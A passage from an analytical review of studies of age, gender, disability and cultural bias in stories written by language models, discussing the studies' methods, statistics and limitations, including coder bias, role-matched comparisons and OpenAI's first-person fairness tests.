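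Here $\tilde{a}_N$, $\tilde{a}_Y$ and $\tilde{a}_O$ are the median ages in the neutral, younger and older stories. A value of 0 means that the default matches the younger age, and 1 means that it matches the older age. The overall medians give (30 − 23) / (72 − 23), or 0.14. The average of the values for each model and topic was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.28. This is probably higher than 0.14 because protagonists were older for some topics, such as new technology, where the median was 38.

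Only 24% of the neutral stories stated an age, and Claude had to infer the age in the rest from clues such as career stage. The median was also 30 among the stories that stated an age, which suggests that the overall median isn't just a result of Claude assuming most people are about 30.

The researchers also used a second method that didn't depend on estimated ages. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, to compare each neutral story's similarity to the younger-adult stories with its similarity to the older-adult stories. The neutral stories were closer to the younger-adult stories for 21 of the 22 topics, all except current politics.

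### Who helps, and who solves the problem

Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults. The protagonist resolved the central problem in 46% of stories about older adults, compared with 57% of those about younger adults. The models differed considerably, as the table shows. The figures for help exclude stories in which the helper's age was unclear.

| Share of stories | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
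|---|---|---|---|
| Younger protagonist solves the problem | 58% | 48% | 64% |
| Protagonist of unspecified age solves it | 68% | 59% | 76% |
| Older protagonist solves it | 58% | 47% | 33% |
| Older person helps younger protagonist | 25% | 48% | 19% |
| Peer helps younger protagonist | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Younger person helps older protagonist | 41% | 76% | 50% |
| Peer helps older protagonist | 8% | 0% | 17% |

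When both kinds of help are counted, younger and older protagonists received help at similar rates, about 60% and 63% across the three models. In the stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists received help slightly less often than younger ones. The two groups differ more clearly in who helps them. Younger protagonists have friends and colleagues as well as mentors, while older ones depend mostly on younger people and rarely help each other.

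The default age could explain part of this. If models also default to an age of about 30 for bank clerks and neighbours, most of the characters who could help a 72-year-old will be younger. The study measured default ages only for protagonists, so this is a guess.

The difference in who solves the problem comes almost entirely from Llama, the oldest of the three models. In all three models, protagonists of unspecified age also solved their own problems more often than younger adults did. Mentioning any age may therefore lead a model to write about someone who needs guidance.

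### Why three similar stories are not three pieces of evidence

The difference between 57% and 46% looks statistically significant if all 198 stories in each group count as independent. The standard test divides the difference by its standard error, using the combined share of 51.5%:

$$z = \frac{0.57 - 0.46}{\sqrt{0.515 \times 0.485 \times \left(\frac{1}{198} + \frac{1}{198}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

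A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. But each group consists of 66 sets of three stories, and the stories in a set share a model and a prompt. If a model always wrote the same plot for a prompt, asking three times would triple the number of stories without adding information about how it treats older people. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, and the researchers found the repeated stories so similar that, for most topics, they read only one from each set in their qualitative analysis.

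A common correction divides $z$ by a factor that depends on the number of stories in each set, $m$, and the correlation between their outcomes, $\rho$:

$$z_{adjusted} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}}$$

With three stories per set, a correlation of 0.5 reduces $z$ from 2.2 to about 1.5. If the repeats were identical, $z$ would fall to 1.3. A correlation of about 0.12 is enough to bring $z$ below 1.96. This calculation is rough because it ignores that the younger and older stories share topics and models, which could make the comparison more precise.

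Sojib and colleagues used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "younger" and "older" and counts how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. They also calculated a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or drawing thousands of new samples from the existing stories, and kept the repeated stories together in these draws. They counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The difference in problem-solving didn't meet this standard, although they don't report its p-value or interval.

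That doesn't show that the models treat the two groups equally. If the repeats were identical, a rough 95% interval would run from 6 points in favour of older protagonists to 28 points in favour of younger ones. The evidence is stronger for the gap in Llama's stories, where $z$ would be about 3.6 if the stories were independent and about 2.1 if the repeats were identical. However, singling out the largest of three gaps after seeing the results calls for stronger evidence than usual.

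### Praise that presupposes decline

When the researchers read the stories themselves, they found differences that the codes did not capture. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, an automated refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its owner. In a third, a mentor tells a younger protagonist that professional development is "a map you redraw" and leaves the decisions to the protagonist. A code for "received help" covers all three, although only the daughter and the refrigerator take a decision away from the person they help.

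The daughter and the refrigerator both come from stories about automated systems, a topic that lends itself to plots about losing control. The researchers also read those stories more thoroughly than the stories on other topics. They did not count how often helpers made decisions for older and younger protagonists, so the examples can't show how large the difference is.

Some compliments also assume that older people are in decline. One of Llama's stories about career growth includes the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change." The word "despite" makes sense only if readers expect a woman of Margaret's age to be reluctant. In a story by GPT-5, a woman learns to present with confidence "without apologizing for her age", which implies that her age might call for an apology. In a story by Gemini, Arthur receives an "Innovation Lead" award, which the story contrasts with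 a retirement plaque.

All three passages would probably receive positive sentiment scores, and under a plot code the protagonists would count as responsible for their own success. But a story can describe a real prejudice without endorsing it. If Margaret's employer had doubted her because of her age, the same sentence could accurately describe what she overcame. The problem is clearer when the narrator assumes that age is an obstacle.

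### Supervision and inspiration in stories about disability

*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern on a larger scale. Five models wrote roughly 25,000 stories about everyday situations such as crossing a street or working at a job. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no specified diagnosis.

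According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026), the characters with intellectual disabilities were supervised more and were less involved in decisions. The stories often made these characters seem younger, even when the stories gave no age, and were more likely to present them as a source of inspiration. The news report doesn't give the size of these differences.

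The comparison has a weakness because a writer given a diagnosis in a prompt will usually assume it matters to the plot, and the other prompts contain no comparable detail. Stories about people with, say, asthma would have helped to separate the effect of intellectual disability from the effect of mentioning any condition. Some people with intellectual disabilities do receive support when they cross a street or go to work, so a difference in supervision isn't necessarily a misrepresentation, but making an adult seem like a child is much harder to defend.

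In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three models write social media posts as people with various disabilities and as people in general, then compared the posts with real ones by disabled people on Reddit. The models often idealised life with a disability and left out difficulties that real users described. They also associated careers and entertainment more with people in general than with disabled people. Reddit isn't a perfect standard, because people may be more likely to post when they are struggling. The posts also aren't stories, so they can't show who solves a problem.

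The closest evidence on plots about migrants comes from journalism. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) identified recurring plots in news articles, including one in which immigrants overcome difficulties with the support of "heroic advocates". Models could have learned this plot from human writing, just as they could have learned the white-saviour plots that Shieh and colleagues found. To show that models favour the immigrant plot, researchers would need to code model-written stories about migrants and non-migrants with the same problems.

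### Language models as coders

The studies of ageing and intellectual disability both used a language model to code the stories. This makes it possible to code thousands of plots, but the coding model may have the same biases as the model that wrote the stories. If both were trained on texts in which grandchildren solve their grandparents' problems with technology, the coding model might record a grandson as solving a problem that his grandmother solved after one short lesson.

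Sojib and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a coder from a different developer than the three models that wrote the stories. Models from different developers can still be trained on many of the same texts. The study's embedding model was from the Gemini family, so it was more closely related to one of the story-writing models.

The coder, Claude, can also discover which group a character belongs to. It didn't receive the age condition or the name of the model that wrote the story, but 74% of the stories about older adults stated the protagonist's age. Its instructions also said the task was part of a study of age representation and asked it to list age stereotypes, including "dependence". These instructions may make Claude look harder for signs of dependence when a character is old.

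Even a small bias of this kind could create a false difference. Suppose half of the younger and half of the older protagonists really solve their own problems. If the coder is always right about younger protagonists but wrongly credits someone else in one-fifth of the cases where an older protagonist succeeds, the measured shares would be 50% and 40%. This 10-point gap is nearly as large as the difference in the ageing study, yet the coder would code 95% of all stories correctly. Researchers therefore need to check accuracy separately for each group.

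Sojib and colleagues left validation by independent human coders to future work. Their check on stated ages supports the default age of 30, but no comparable check supports the codes for who solved the problem. Who solved it can also be ambiguous. When a grandmother completes a bank transfer after her grandson explains the app, one careful reader might credit her alone and another might credit both. In *Once Upon a Bias*, a language model's judgements of agency and related qualities agreed poorly with those of human reviewers, so researchers can't assume that a model's codes are highly accurate.

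A direct test would be to change a character's age in a finished story, for instance from 72 to 30, adjust only the details that no longer fit, and have the model code the story again. If its answer to who solved the problem changes, the model is responding to age instead of the plot.

### Readers from the culture portrayed

Human coders can also miss things, especially in stories about places they don't know. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, therefore asked people from across India to identify errors in stories about their own regions. They first showed English stories by GPT-4 to nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys, all from one academic institution. The participants highlighted passages that seemed wrong and explained why. From these comments, the researchers developed seven categories:

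- cultural inaccuracies
- unlikely scenarios
- clichés
- oversimplifications
- factual errors
- linguistic errors
- logical errors

Outsiders would find many of the errors hard to recognise. One participant objected to a story in which the streets of Pune were decorated for a single wedding. Another pointed out that a dish was called only "Kolkata fish curry", with no specific name, even though the city has more than one fish curry.

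In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 regions read 540 stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. They marked at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.42 per story. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more misrepresentations than English stories, while those in languages with fewer digital resources, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many. Stories set in small towns and villages had more misrepresentations than those set in large cities.

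The categories behind the 88% figure include spelling mistakes and inconsistent plots as well as stereotypes, so it isn't the share of stories that contained stereotypes. Linguistic errors account for much of the increase in Indian languages. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the languages with the fewest resources, probably because those stories mentioned fewer local foods, customs and other cultural details that they could get wrong. Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story, 3.5, but also the fewest cultural details.

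Each annotator read a separate set of five stories, so the rates depend on how strictly each person judged. Bhagat and colleagues had no stories about another country for comparison, and they didn't code who helped whom. Their results therefore show that errors are common in stories about India, but they don't show whether Indian characters have less agency than others.

The researchers turned many of the errors into questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. On average, the models correctly answered about 77% of the English questions and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes, which suggests that they often have the knowledge but don't use it when writing a story. Some correct answers may have been guesses, since about 43% of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false.

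### Event chains in human-written fairy tales

A model that gives men the decisive roles may be repeating an old pattern in human-written stories, so those stories are another useful comparison. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 278 fairy tales using event chains, which list what each character does or experiences in order. An event chain for Cinderella might be "clean, weep, dance, flee, marry".

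Like *Riveter*, their software links each verb to the characters who perform or receive the action. It also selects the verbs that matter to the plot, puts the events in order and groups similar verbs, such as "cook" and "bake". Human annotators checked 188 sentences from 11 stories. The software assigned the right gender in 97% of cases and the right relation between character and event in 87%, but its choice of important events matched the annotators' in only 73%.

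Male characters accounted for 69% of the 33,577 events, so a simple count would make most kinds of event seem typical of male characters. The researchers used odds ratios to correct for this. If killings are 2% of male characters' events and 1% of female characters' events, the odds ratio is about 2, regardless of how many events each gender has in total.

About a quarter of the 257 combinations of event and role differed significantly by gender, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Female characters did more of the cleaning and cooking, and male characters' events more often involved success, failure or aggression. Contrary to the usual stereotypes, male characters were more likely to help others, often by supporting their parents or joining someone's quest, and female characters were 6.8 times as likely to defy authority, as in tales about daughters who disobey their parents.

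*A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined 624 tales, in which male characters outnumbered female ones by about two to one. The order of events also differed by gender. About a fifth of the pairs of consecutive events showed a difference, although many of the pairs were rare. Before marrying, women tend to weep and men tend to kill, a difference that a count of marriages would miss.

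Event chains capture more of the plot than word counts do, but they still don't show who solves the central problem. The software that Toro Isaza and colleagues used can record an event as real when a character only imagines it. It can also miss a kidnapping if the narrator says only that one character picked up another and ran. Both studies cover old tales, mostly European in the first, and neither compares them with stories by language models. Researchers would need to apply the same method to human-written and model-written stories with similar plots to find out whether models reduce or exaggerate these differences.

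## Who is given thoughts and feelings

Event chains and plot codes record what characters do, but not what they think or feel. In a story about a grandmother learning online banking, the narrator might describe her worry throughout or mention only her grandson's impatience. The evidence on whose thoughts and feelings language models describe in their stories is limited, but some of it suggests that they describe women's more than men's. People often claim, by contrast, that stories describe the thoughts and feelings of disadvantaged groups less.

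### Five ways to count an inner life

In this invented passage, Elena is about to get help with chemistry:

"Elena was afraid and ashamed. Mark watched her shuffle the exam papers. She will never ask, he thought. He wanted to get her through one paper before nine. He pulled out a chair, and Elena felt her hands start to shake."

| Measure | Elena | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of thinking, feeling or wanting | 1 (felt) | 2 (thought, wanted) |
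| Named emotions | 2 (afraid, ashamed) | 0 |
| Stated goals | 0 | 1 (one paper before nine) |
| Reported thoughts | 0 | 1 ("She will never ask") |
| Point of view | Last sentence | Middle three sentences |

A researcher who counts emotions would conclude that Elena has the richer inner life, but counting goals or thoughts would favor Mark. The counts are also unreliable. A word list would probably count "felt" as an emotion, although it describes a physical sensation here. Without the first sentence, Elena would have no named emotions, but readers would still infer fear from her shaking hands. *SAGE* (2026), a scheme in which a language model rates literary texts, includes a reminder in its instructions that restrained expression isn't shallow.

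Human readers can take such hints into account. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, rated passages from 1 to 5 on three relevant scales. Focalization is the degree to which events come through a character's perspective, internal emotion covers feelings, and internal cognition covers thoughts, reasoning and motives. Trembling hands can raise the emotion score, but direct access to the feeling raises it further. Annotators agreed fairly well, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.75 across these scales and two others, for conflict and for changes in a character's condition. However, each score describes a whole passage, so Elena and Mark would share one, and the scales can't yet be used to compare groups of characters.

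Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, which studies conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They found word lists too coarse, so they wrote a codebook for recording who treats whom as having a mind. Two trained coders using it agreed closely, although the final check covered only 30 messages for each type of attribution. Coding stories requires the same distinction, because "Elena was afraid" could be the narrator's statement or Mark's guess.

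Another reason stated goals may be a poor measure of differences between groups is that nearly every character may state one. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, characters written by language models tend to have transparent motivations.

### Little direct evidence

Few studies compare the thoughts and feelings that model-written stories give to different groups, and most of the evidence comes from research on other questions. *Marked Personas* (2023) collected model-written stories about characters of a particular race or gender and identified the words that set each group's stories apart. "Felt", "identity" and "fit" were all distinctive of stories about non-binary characters. Many of the feelings in these stories may therefore concern the character's own gender, which would give the character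 a narrow inner life.

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) describes a similar tendency in a small set of ChatGPT responses, 40 for each type of main character. Non-binary characters were often called "beacons of resilience", and one woman faced "a sea of gender-based obstacles". Descriptions of characters without a specified gender were more generic.

Human fiction may be one source of gender differences. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* found that female protagonists were less strongly associated with intellect than male ones, and more strongly with appearance, in both the human stories and those by GPT-3.5. But a character can seem intelligent without the narrator reporting any of her thoughts, so this is only indirect evidence about which characters are given thoughts and feelings.

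There is even less evidence for disability and nationality. The study by Coffey and colleagues is mostly about agency, and the audit of an OpenAI model's descriptions of migrants used prompts that explicitly requested emotions.

### Feelings for women and plans for men

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) is the study that most directly addresses gender and characters' thoughts and feelings, but it is very small. McKenna and Tshuma submitted a total of 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Sixteen were questions about economic development, and the other 96 produced stories. Each chatbot continued two openings for each of 12 names, chosen to suggest different South African communities. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. The researchers posted the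 study without peer review and presented it to a wider audience in an opinion article, *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (2026).

The researchers concluded that female characters had rich inner lives while male characters made plans. In one story by Grok, Nompilo Tshuma feels a "familiar weight in her chest", and the plot revolves around a text message from a former lover. In one story by ChatGPT, Schalk sets out a timetable that runs from a family celebration that evening to joining an engineering society in February. Whatever the family's race, fathers were stoic and smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried and hugged their children.

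The contrast between Nompilo and Schalk could have several causes. She has a Black African name and he has an Afrikaner one, and the list had no Afrikaner women's names, so race and gender are hard to separate. The two stories also seem to continue different openings. Schalk's plan to thank his teachers fits the one about the certificate, while the rooster Nompilo listens to fits the one about getting out of bed. Someone who has just finished school has an obvious reason to plan the coming year.

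Each chatbot wrote only one story for each name and opening, and *Insidious by Design* contains no counts and no measure of agreement between the two readers. Two of the names are the researchers' own. ChatGPT first responded to McKenna's prompt with a mystery set in a New York apartment. When she repeated the prompt while logged in to her own account, it wrote about a higher education researcher in Makhanda, where McKenna works. The researchers call the study exploratory and its findings suggestive.

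Even a small study can provide a counterexample to the claim that characters from disadvantaged groups are given less of an inner life. The character Nompilo has a detailed inner life but no career or plans. She is disadvantaged in agency, and the attention to her feelings could make this harder to notice.

However, the division between feelings and plans is less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. Jacobus, an Afrikaner man, lies in bed imagining the company he will run in ten years, a thought that should raise a score for internal cognition. Mthokozisi Sithole, a Zulu man, has a notebook with a business idea and half-written poems. Jean, whom Grok made a woman, wants to offer free workshops on financial literacy. All three have inner lives. If there is a difference, the women mostly feel and the men mostly intend. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds also distinguish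 feeling from intending.

### Angry men and sad women

Two characters can also have the same number of feelings but different ones. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave five models 7,586 events that people had described in an international survey, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. They told the models to answer as a man or as a woman and to name the main emotion that person would feel. The table shows how often the models gave some of the most common answers.

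| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Disappointment | 5,567 | 6,441 |

The largest version of Llama 2 assigned anger to men about five times as often as to women, while Mistral 7B had the smallest gender differences. When the models assigned anger to a man, they also assigned it to a woman in 53% of cases. The models' pattern did not match the emotions that men and women had reported in the survey.

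Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that anger involves more agency than sadness, because an angry person believes they deserve better and wants to do something about it, while a sad person feels helpless. This would explain how women could be given plenty of feeling but little agency. Disappointment doesn't fit the argument well, because the researchers group it with anger as a sign of agency and self-worth, yet the models chose it more often for women.

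The study can't show whether women receive more feelings overall, because the models had to name exactly one emotion per event for each gender. The instructions may also have encouraged stereotypes, because one version of them described staying true to the role's "characteristics and attributes" as "critical", and the role of "a man" specifies only gender.

A later study used a less leading task and found almost no difference. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and swapped the gender in each. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, then chose all the likely emotions from a list of 26. The researchers tested each emotion in each model for a difference between men and women. Only four of the 155 tests had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about eight expected by chance, and none of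 the four involved GPT-5 mini.

The models could choose several emotions per person, so this study also compared how many they chose for women and for men. GPT-5 mini chose 4,610 emotions for women and 4,553 for men, and no model's totals differed by more than about 3%. Small differences may still exist. The test is less likely to detect them because it treats the answers for women and men as unrelated, although they come from the same descriptions.

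It's unclear whether the newer models or the different task explain the contrast. Other studies that gave models a persona found a pattern similar to the 2024 one. In *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), companion chatbots with a male persona chose anger more often than those with a female or gender-neutral one. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which combined nationality with gender, models linked anger with men and sadness with women but assigned joy to both about equally. They also attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region. These findings suggest that stereotypes appear more readily when a model plays a man or a woman than when it describes one. A storyteller describes characters more often than it plays them, except in first-person stories.

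All of these studies asked for emotions directly. Researchers would have to detect emotions in finished stories to find out which feelings appear unprompted, and the software for this may treat men and women differently. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports the problem in its title. Such software could find more feeling in women's first-person stories even if men's contained just as much.

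### When characters are too alike

Characters from the same group can each have thoughts and feelings but still be hard to tell apart. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, measured how similar ChatGPT's texts about the same group were to one another. In July 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They collected 500 texts for each group in each of 13 formats, such as stories, biographies and social media profiles.

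The researchers used an embedding model to calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of texts about the same group in the same format:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the two texts. The value is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men were.

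A difference of 0.33 standard deviations is modest. If the similarities roughly follow a normal distribution, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For women and men, the figure would be 51%. The standard errors are tiny because the analysis covers nearly 13 million pairs, but those pairs come from only 52,000 texts, each used in 499 pairs, so the estimates are less precise than the standard errors suggest.

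The racial difference also appeared with six other ways of measuring similarity, but the gender difference among Asian and White Americans changed with the method. All seven methods used embedding models, which can be biased. If these models give more weight to the words "African American" than to the rest of a text, two different stories could score as similar. Counting distinct plots, jobs and problems would check the result without relying on embeddings.

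Evidence from other models is less direct. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) asked four models to answer questions as members of various groups and found that their answers were less varied than those of real people in nearly every comparison. It also argues that this does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. The finding doesn't show that the models' answers vary less for minorities than for White people, so it doesn't replicate the result from Lee and colleagues.

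Sameness matters because a reader who meets the same character repeatedly may come to see a group as a type. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of stories about Chinese people that mention kung fu. But sameness is separate from whether the characters have thoughts. For example, 100 stories might each have a Black student who lies awake, worries about money and remembers what his grandmother gave up for him. These students all have the same inner life. Another 100 stories might be about characters as different as a pilot, a thief and a cook, but report none of their thoughts. A similarity score would flag only the first set, and a count of thoughts only the second.

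The South African stories resemble the first set. McKenna and Tshuma found that characters with Black African names repeatedly had the same background of townships, money worries and family sacrifice, even when the stories described their feelings richly.

### Comparing characters in the same role

Readers usually learn more about a main character's thoughts than about those of a helper who appears in one scene. If most helpers belong to one group, readers will learn less on average about what that group's characters think and feel, even if models portray helpers from every group alike. Researchers therefore need to compare characters who have the same role.

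Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, come closest to such a comparison. They had six models write stories about one man and one woman in a set relationship, such as a couple, two hackathon teammates or a career consultant and a client. They counted the emotion words in sentences linked to each character. In five of the models, women had an average of 0.5 to 3.2 more emotion words per story than men. In the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, men had 4.6 more. The prompts also included pictures, but removing them did not change the direction of the difference in any model.

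Part of Gemini's result may come from how much text each character got. Its male characters were the subject of about one more sentence per story than its female characters, which gave them more chances to be given emotion words. In the other models this difference was at most about a third of a sentence, so it can't explain much of the women's lead.

Women were also more often the main character, whom Xu and Wang define as the one who addresses the conflict or leads the cooperation. Their reported correlations imply that the woman had this role in 55% to 73% of the stories where one character clearly did, depending on which model wrote the stories and which of two language models judged them. This could explain some of the women's extra emotion words. It also contradicts the idea that women receive feeling instead of agency, since women had more of both in most of these models' stories.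 However, the judges matched the majority view of four human readers only about 70% of the time.

Xu and Wang argue that the women led these stories but had less psychological depth. They measured depth by whether a character had both good and bad qualities. The largest correlation between this measure and gender was 0.068, which corresponds to a difference of at most 7 percentage points between men and women. The measure also doesn't capture whether a character is given thoughts, because a narrator can call a man generous and vain without describing what he thinks.

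As a control, four of the models also wrote stories about two women or two men. In these stories, one character had on average about 14 more emotion words than the other, compared with about 17 in stories about a man and a woman. Most of the gap therefore appears even when the characters are the same gender. Some of it is probably chance, but much of it could come from the characters' roles in the plot.

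An invented example shows how roles can mislead. Suppose researchers count the thoughts and feelings of tutors and struggling students from two groups.

| | Per struggling student | Per tutor | Share who struggle | Average per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 2 | 20% | 2.8 |
| Group B | 5 | 1 | 80% | 4.2 |

Group B's characters have less interiority in both roles but more on average, because most of them are struggling students, whose worries drive the story. A role-matched comparison gives each role the same weight for both groups:

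$$\Delta = \sum_r w_r \,(m_{A,r} - m_{B,r})$$

Here $m_{A,r}$ and $m_{B,r}$ are the average counts for the two groups in role $r$, and $w_r$ is the weight of that role. With equal weights, $\Delta$ is 1, so Group A's characters have on average one more thought or feeling than Group B's characters in the same role.

Researchers could obtain suitable stories with matched prompts such as "Maria tutors John in chemistry" and "John tutors Maria in chemistry". They would count each character's thoughts, emotions and goals separately, and divide each count by the amount of text about that character. Coders should see "Student 1" and "Student 2" instead of names, so that their expectations about Maria don't affect the scores. The overall averages would still be worth reporting, because matching roles leaves out the harm to a group that never gets the leading role and so misses the attention that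 comes with it.

The classroom stories that Shieh and colleagues collected include thousands of struggling students named Maria or Sarah, enough to test whether models describe Maria's thoughts and feelings as fully as Sarah's. Star students named Juan or Ahmed are too rare for the same kind of test, so researchers would have to request new stories with such characters.

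## Stories in actual use and their effects on readers

Most audits use prompts of a sentence or two. Shieh and colleagues, for example, used a 16-word prompt for a very short story about an American student who does well in science, and left the student's name, gender, race and personality to the model. If real users specify most of these details themselves, the audits measure choices that models seldom make in actual use.

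### What people ask for

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, looked for requests for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They studied conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which the Allen Institute for AI collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers filtered out chats with words typical of other tasks, such as "python", then used a language model to classify whether each remaining user had asked for fiction. When they checked its answers against their own labels for 300 conversations, 97% of the conversations it had marked as fiction were fiction, and it had found 94% of all the fiction.

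By this count, 34% of the 573,453 English conversations involved fiction, a category that includes role-play and erotica. But about 200 people, 2% of the estimated 10,000 who requested fiction, produced more than 80% of those conversations. When the researchers kept one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

The median first prompt in a fiction conversation was 103 words long, more than six times the length of the science-class prompt. About half of the conversations were fanfiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing works, and 27% were sexually explicit.

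The median length is calculated over conversations rather than people, so it mostly reflects heavy users, and occasional users may write much shorter prompts. WildChat's users were probably unusual in other ways too, because they found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and didn't need an account. A parent who wants a bedtime story would more likely open an ordinary chatbot app. WildChat is therefore weak evidence about the bedtime stories and teaching material that several of the audits were designed to imitate.

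### What a detailed prompt leaves open

One WildChat user requested dozens of versions of a story in which Meredith Lexington, a news editor from Los Angeles, and Andrew Bennett, a journalist from Brooklyn, travel back to 1994. One 182-word prompt specifies that Andrew solves a murder and Meredith stops her mother's forced marriage. The user had already decided who appears and who solves each problem, which is most of what the audits count.

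The user still left much of the content to GPT-3.5, asking for "some dialogues" without saying what they should contain. The 679-word reply added the characters' thoughts and feelings. When Meredith meets her mother as a teenager, her heart skips a beat and her voice quivers, while her mother looks surprised and confused.

In fanfiction, even the supporting characters may come from the source material. Another user asked for a scene in which two characters from the video game *Persona 4* reveal that they are evil, and the other characters GPT-4 added were also from the game. If a game has few women, a story based on it will probably have few women too, whatever the model's defaults are.

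Representation ratios are therefore least informative for detailed prompts, because the user or an existing work supplies the cast. Measures of interiority or verb-based agency remain more useful, and researchers could limit them to what the model added. For example, WildChat's most prolific fiction user started the same story thousands of times. In it, Natsuki, a high-school student, goes into labour in a school clubroom. The user made Natsuki the person who needs help. In one continuation, the model wrote that a friend found a phone and paramedics arrived, and it determined how calm or frightened everyone was.

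Some users submit nearly the same prompt many times, so the audits' practice of running an identical prompt 1,000 times is more realistic than it seems. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of prompts were repeats or near-repeats, and the figure was 85% for the ten most prolific users. Someone who requests the same story hundreds of times will repeatedly see a model's default choices.

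Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers use prompts as detailed as those real users write and allow for revisions. They did not count how often users specified a character's race or gender, so it's still unknown how many real requests leave those choices to the model.

### The same request under different names

Even when a request names no group, the user's name can suggest one. ChatGPT may have that name from an earlier conversation or the user's settings. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied such cues at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to, say, a job applicant whose résumé the user is assessing.

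The researchers gave a model the same request under different user names, such as a typical woman's name and a typical man's name. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the replies and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The study covered six OpenAI models and 66 tasks, and used names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

Story writing had the highest rate of harmful stereotypes of any task. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, notes that they were more common in open-ended tasks with long replies. A long story requires many choices about names, jobs and personalities, and any of them can vary with the user's name. For example, the protagonist's gender often matched the gender that the user's name suggested.

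On average across all tasks, fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons showed a harmful stereotype. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, and the newer models stayed below 1% on every task, including story writing. If 1% were the true rate for stories, someone who requested a story every night would get an affected reply three or four times a year. Post-training substantially reduced these stereotypes.

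These figures measure how replies differ between users, so they don't contradict the findings on subordination. If ChatGPT told every user a story in which Mark tutors Maria, the rate would be zero. Differences can also be harmless. A girl may well prefer a story about a girl, provided the heroine gets as much to do as the hero of a boy's story.

OpenAI tested its own products, with its own model as the judge, so independent replication would be valuable. But outside researchers would struggle to repeat the study in full because it used private ChatGPT conversations. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's judgements more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, which makes the results for race less reliable. The study also used only English conversations and treated gender as binary.

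Newer models have replaced all six, but OpenAI still uses the test. The safety reports it published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July both include a first-person fairness evaluation.

### Harms inferred from classroom stories

None of this shows how the stories affect readers. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) considers how students might be affected by the 150,000 classroom stories that Shieh and colleagues had collected. The paper closely reads the "most egregious" stories, selected to show the range of possible harms, so its examples are not typical.

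The table separates what they found in the stories from the effects they inferred.

| Characters | Measured in the stories | Inferred effect on students from the group |
|---|---|---|
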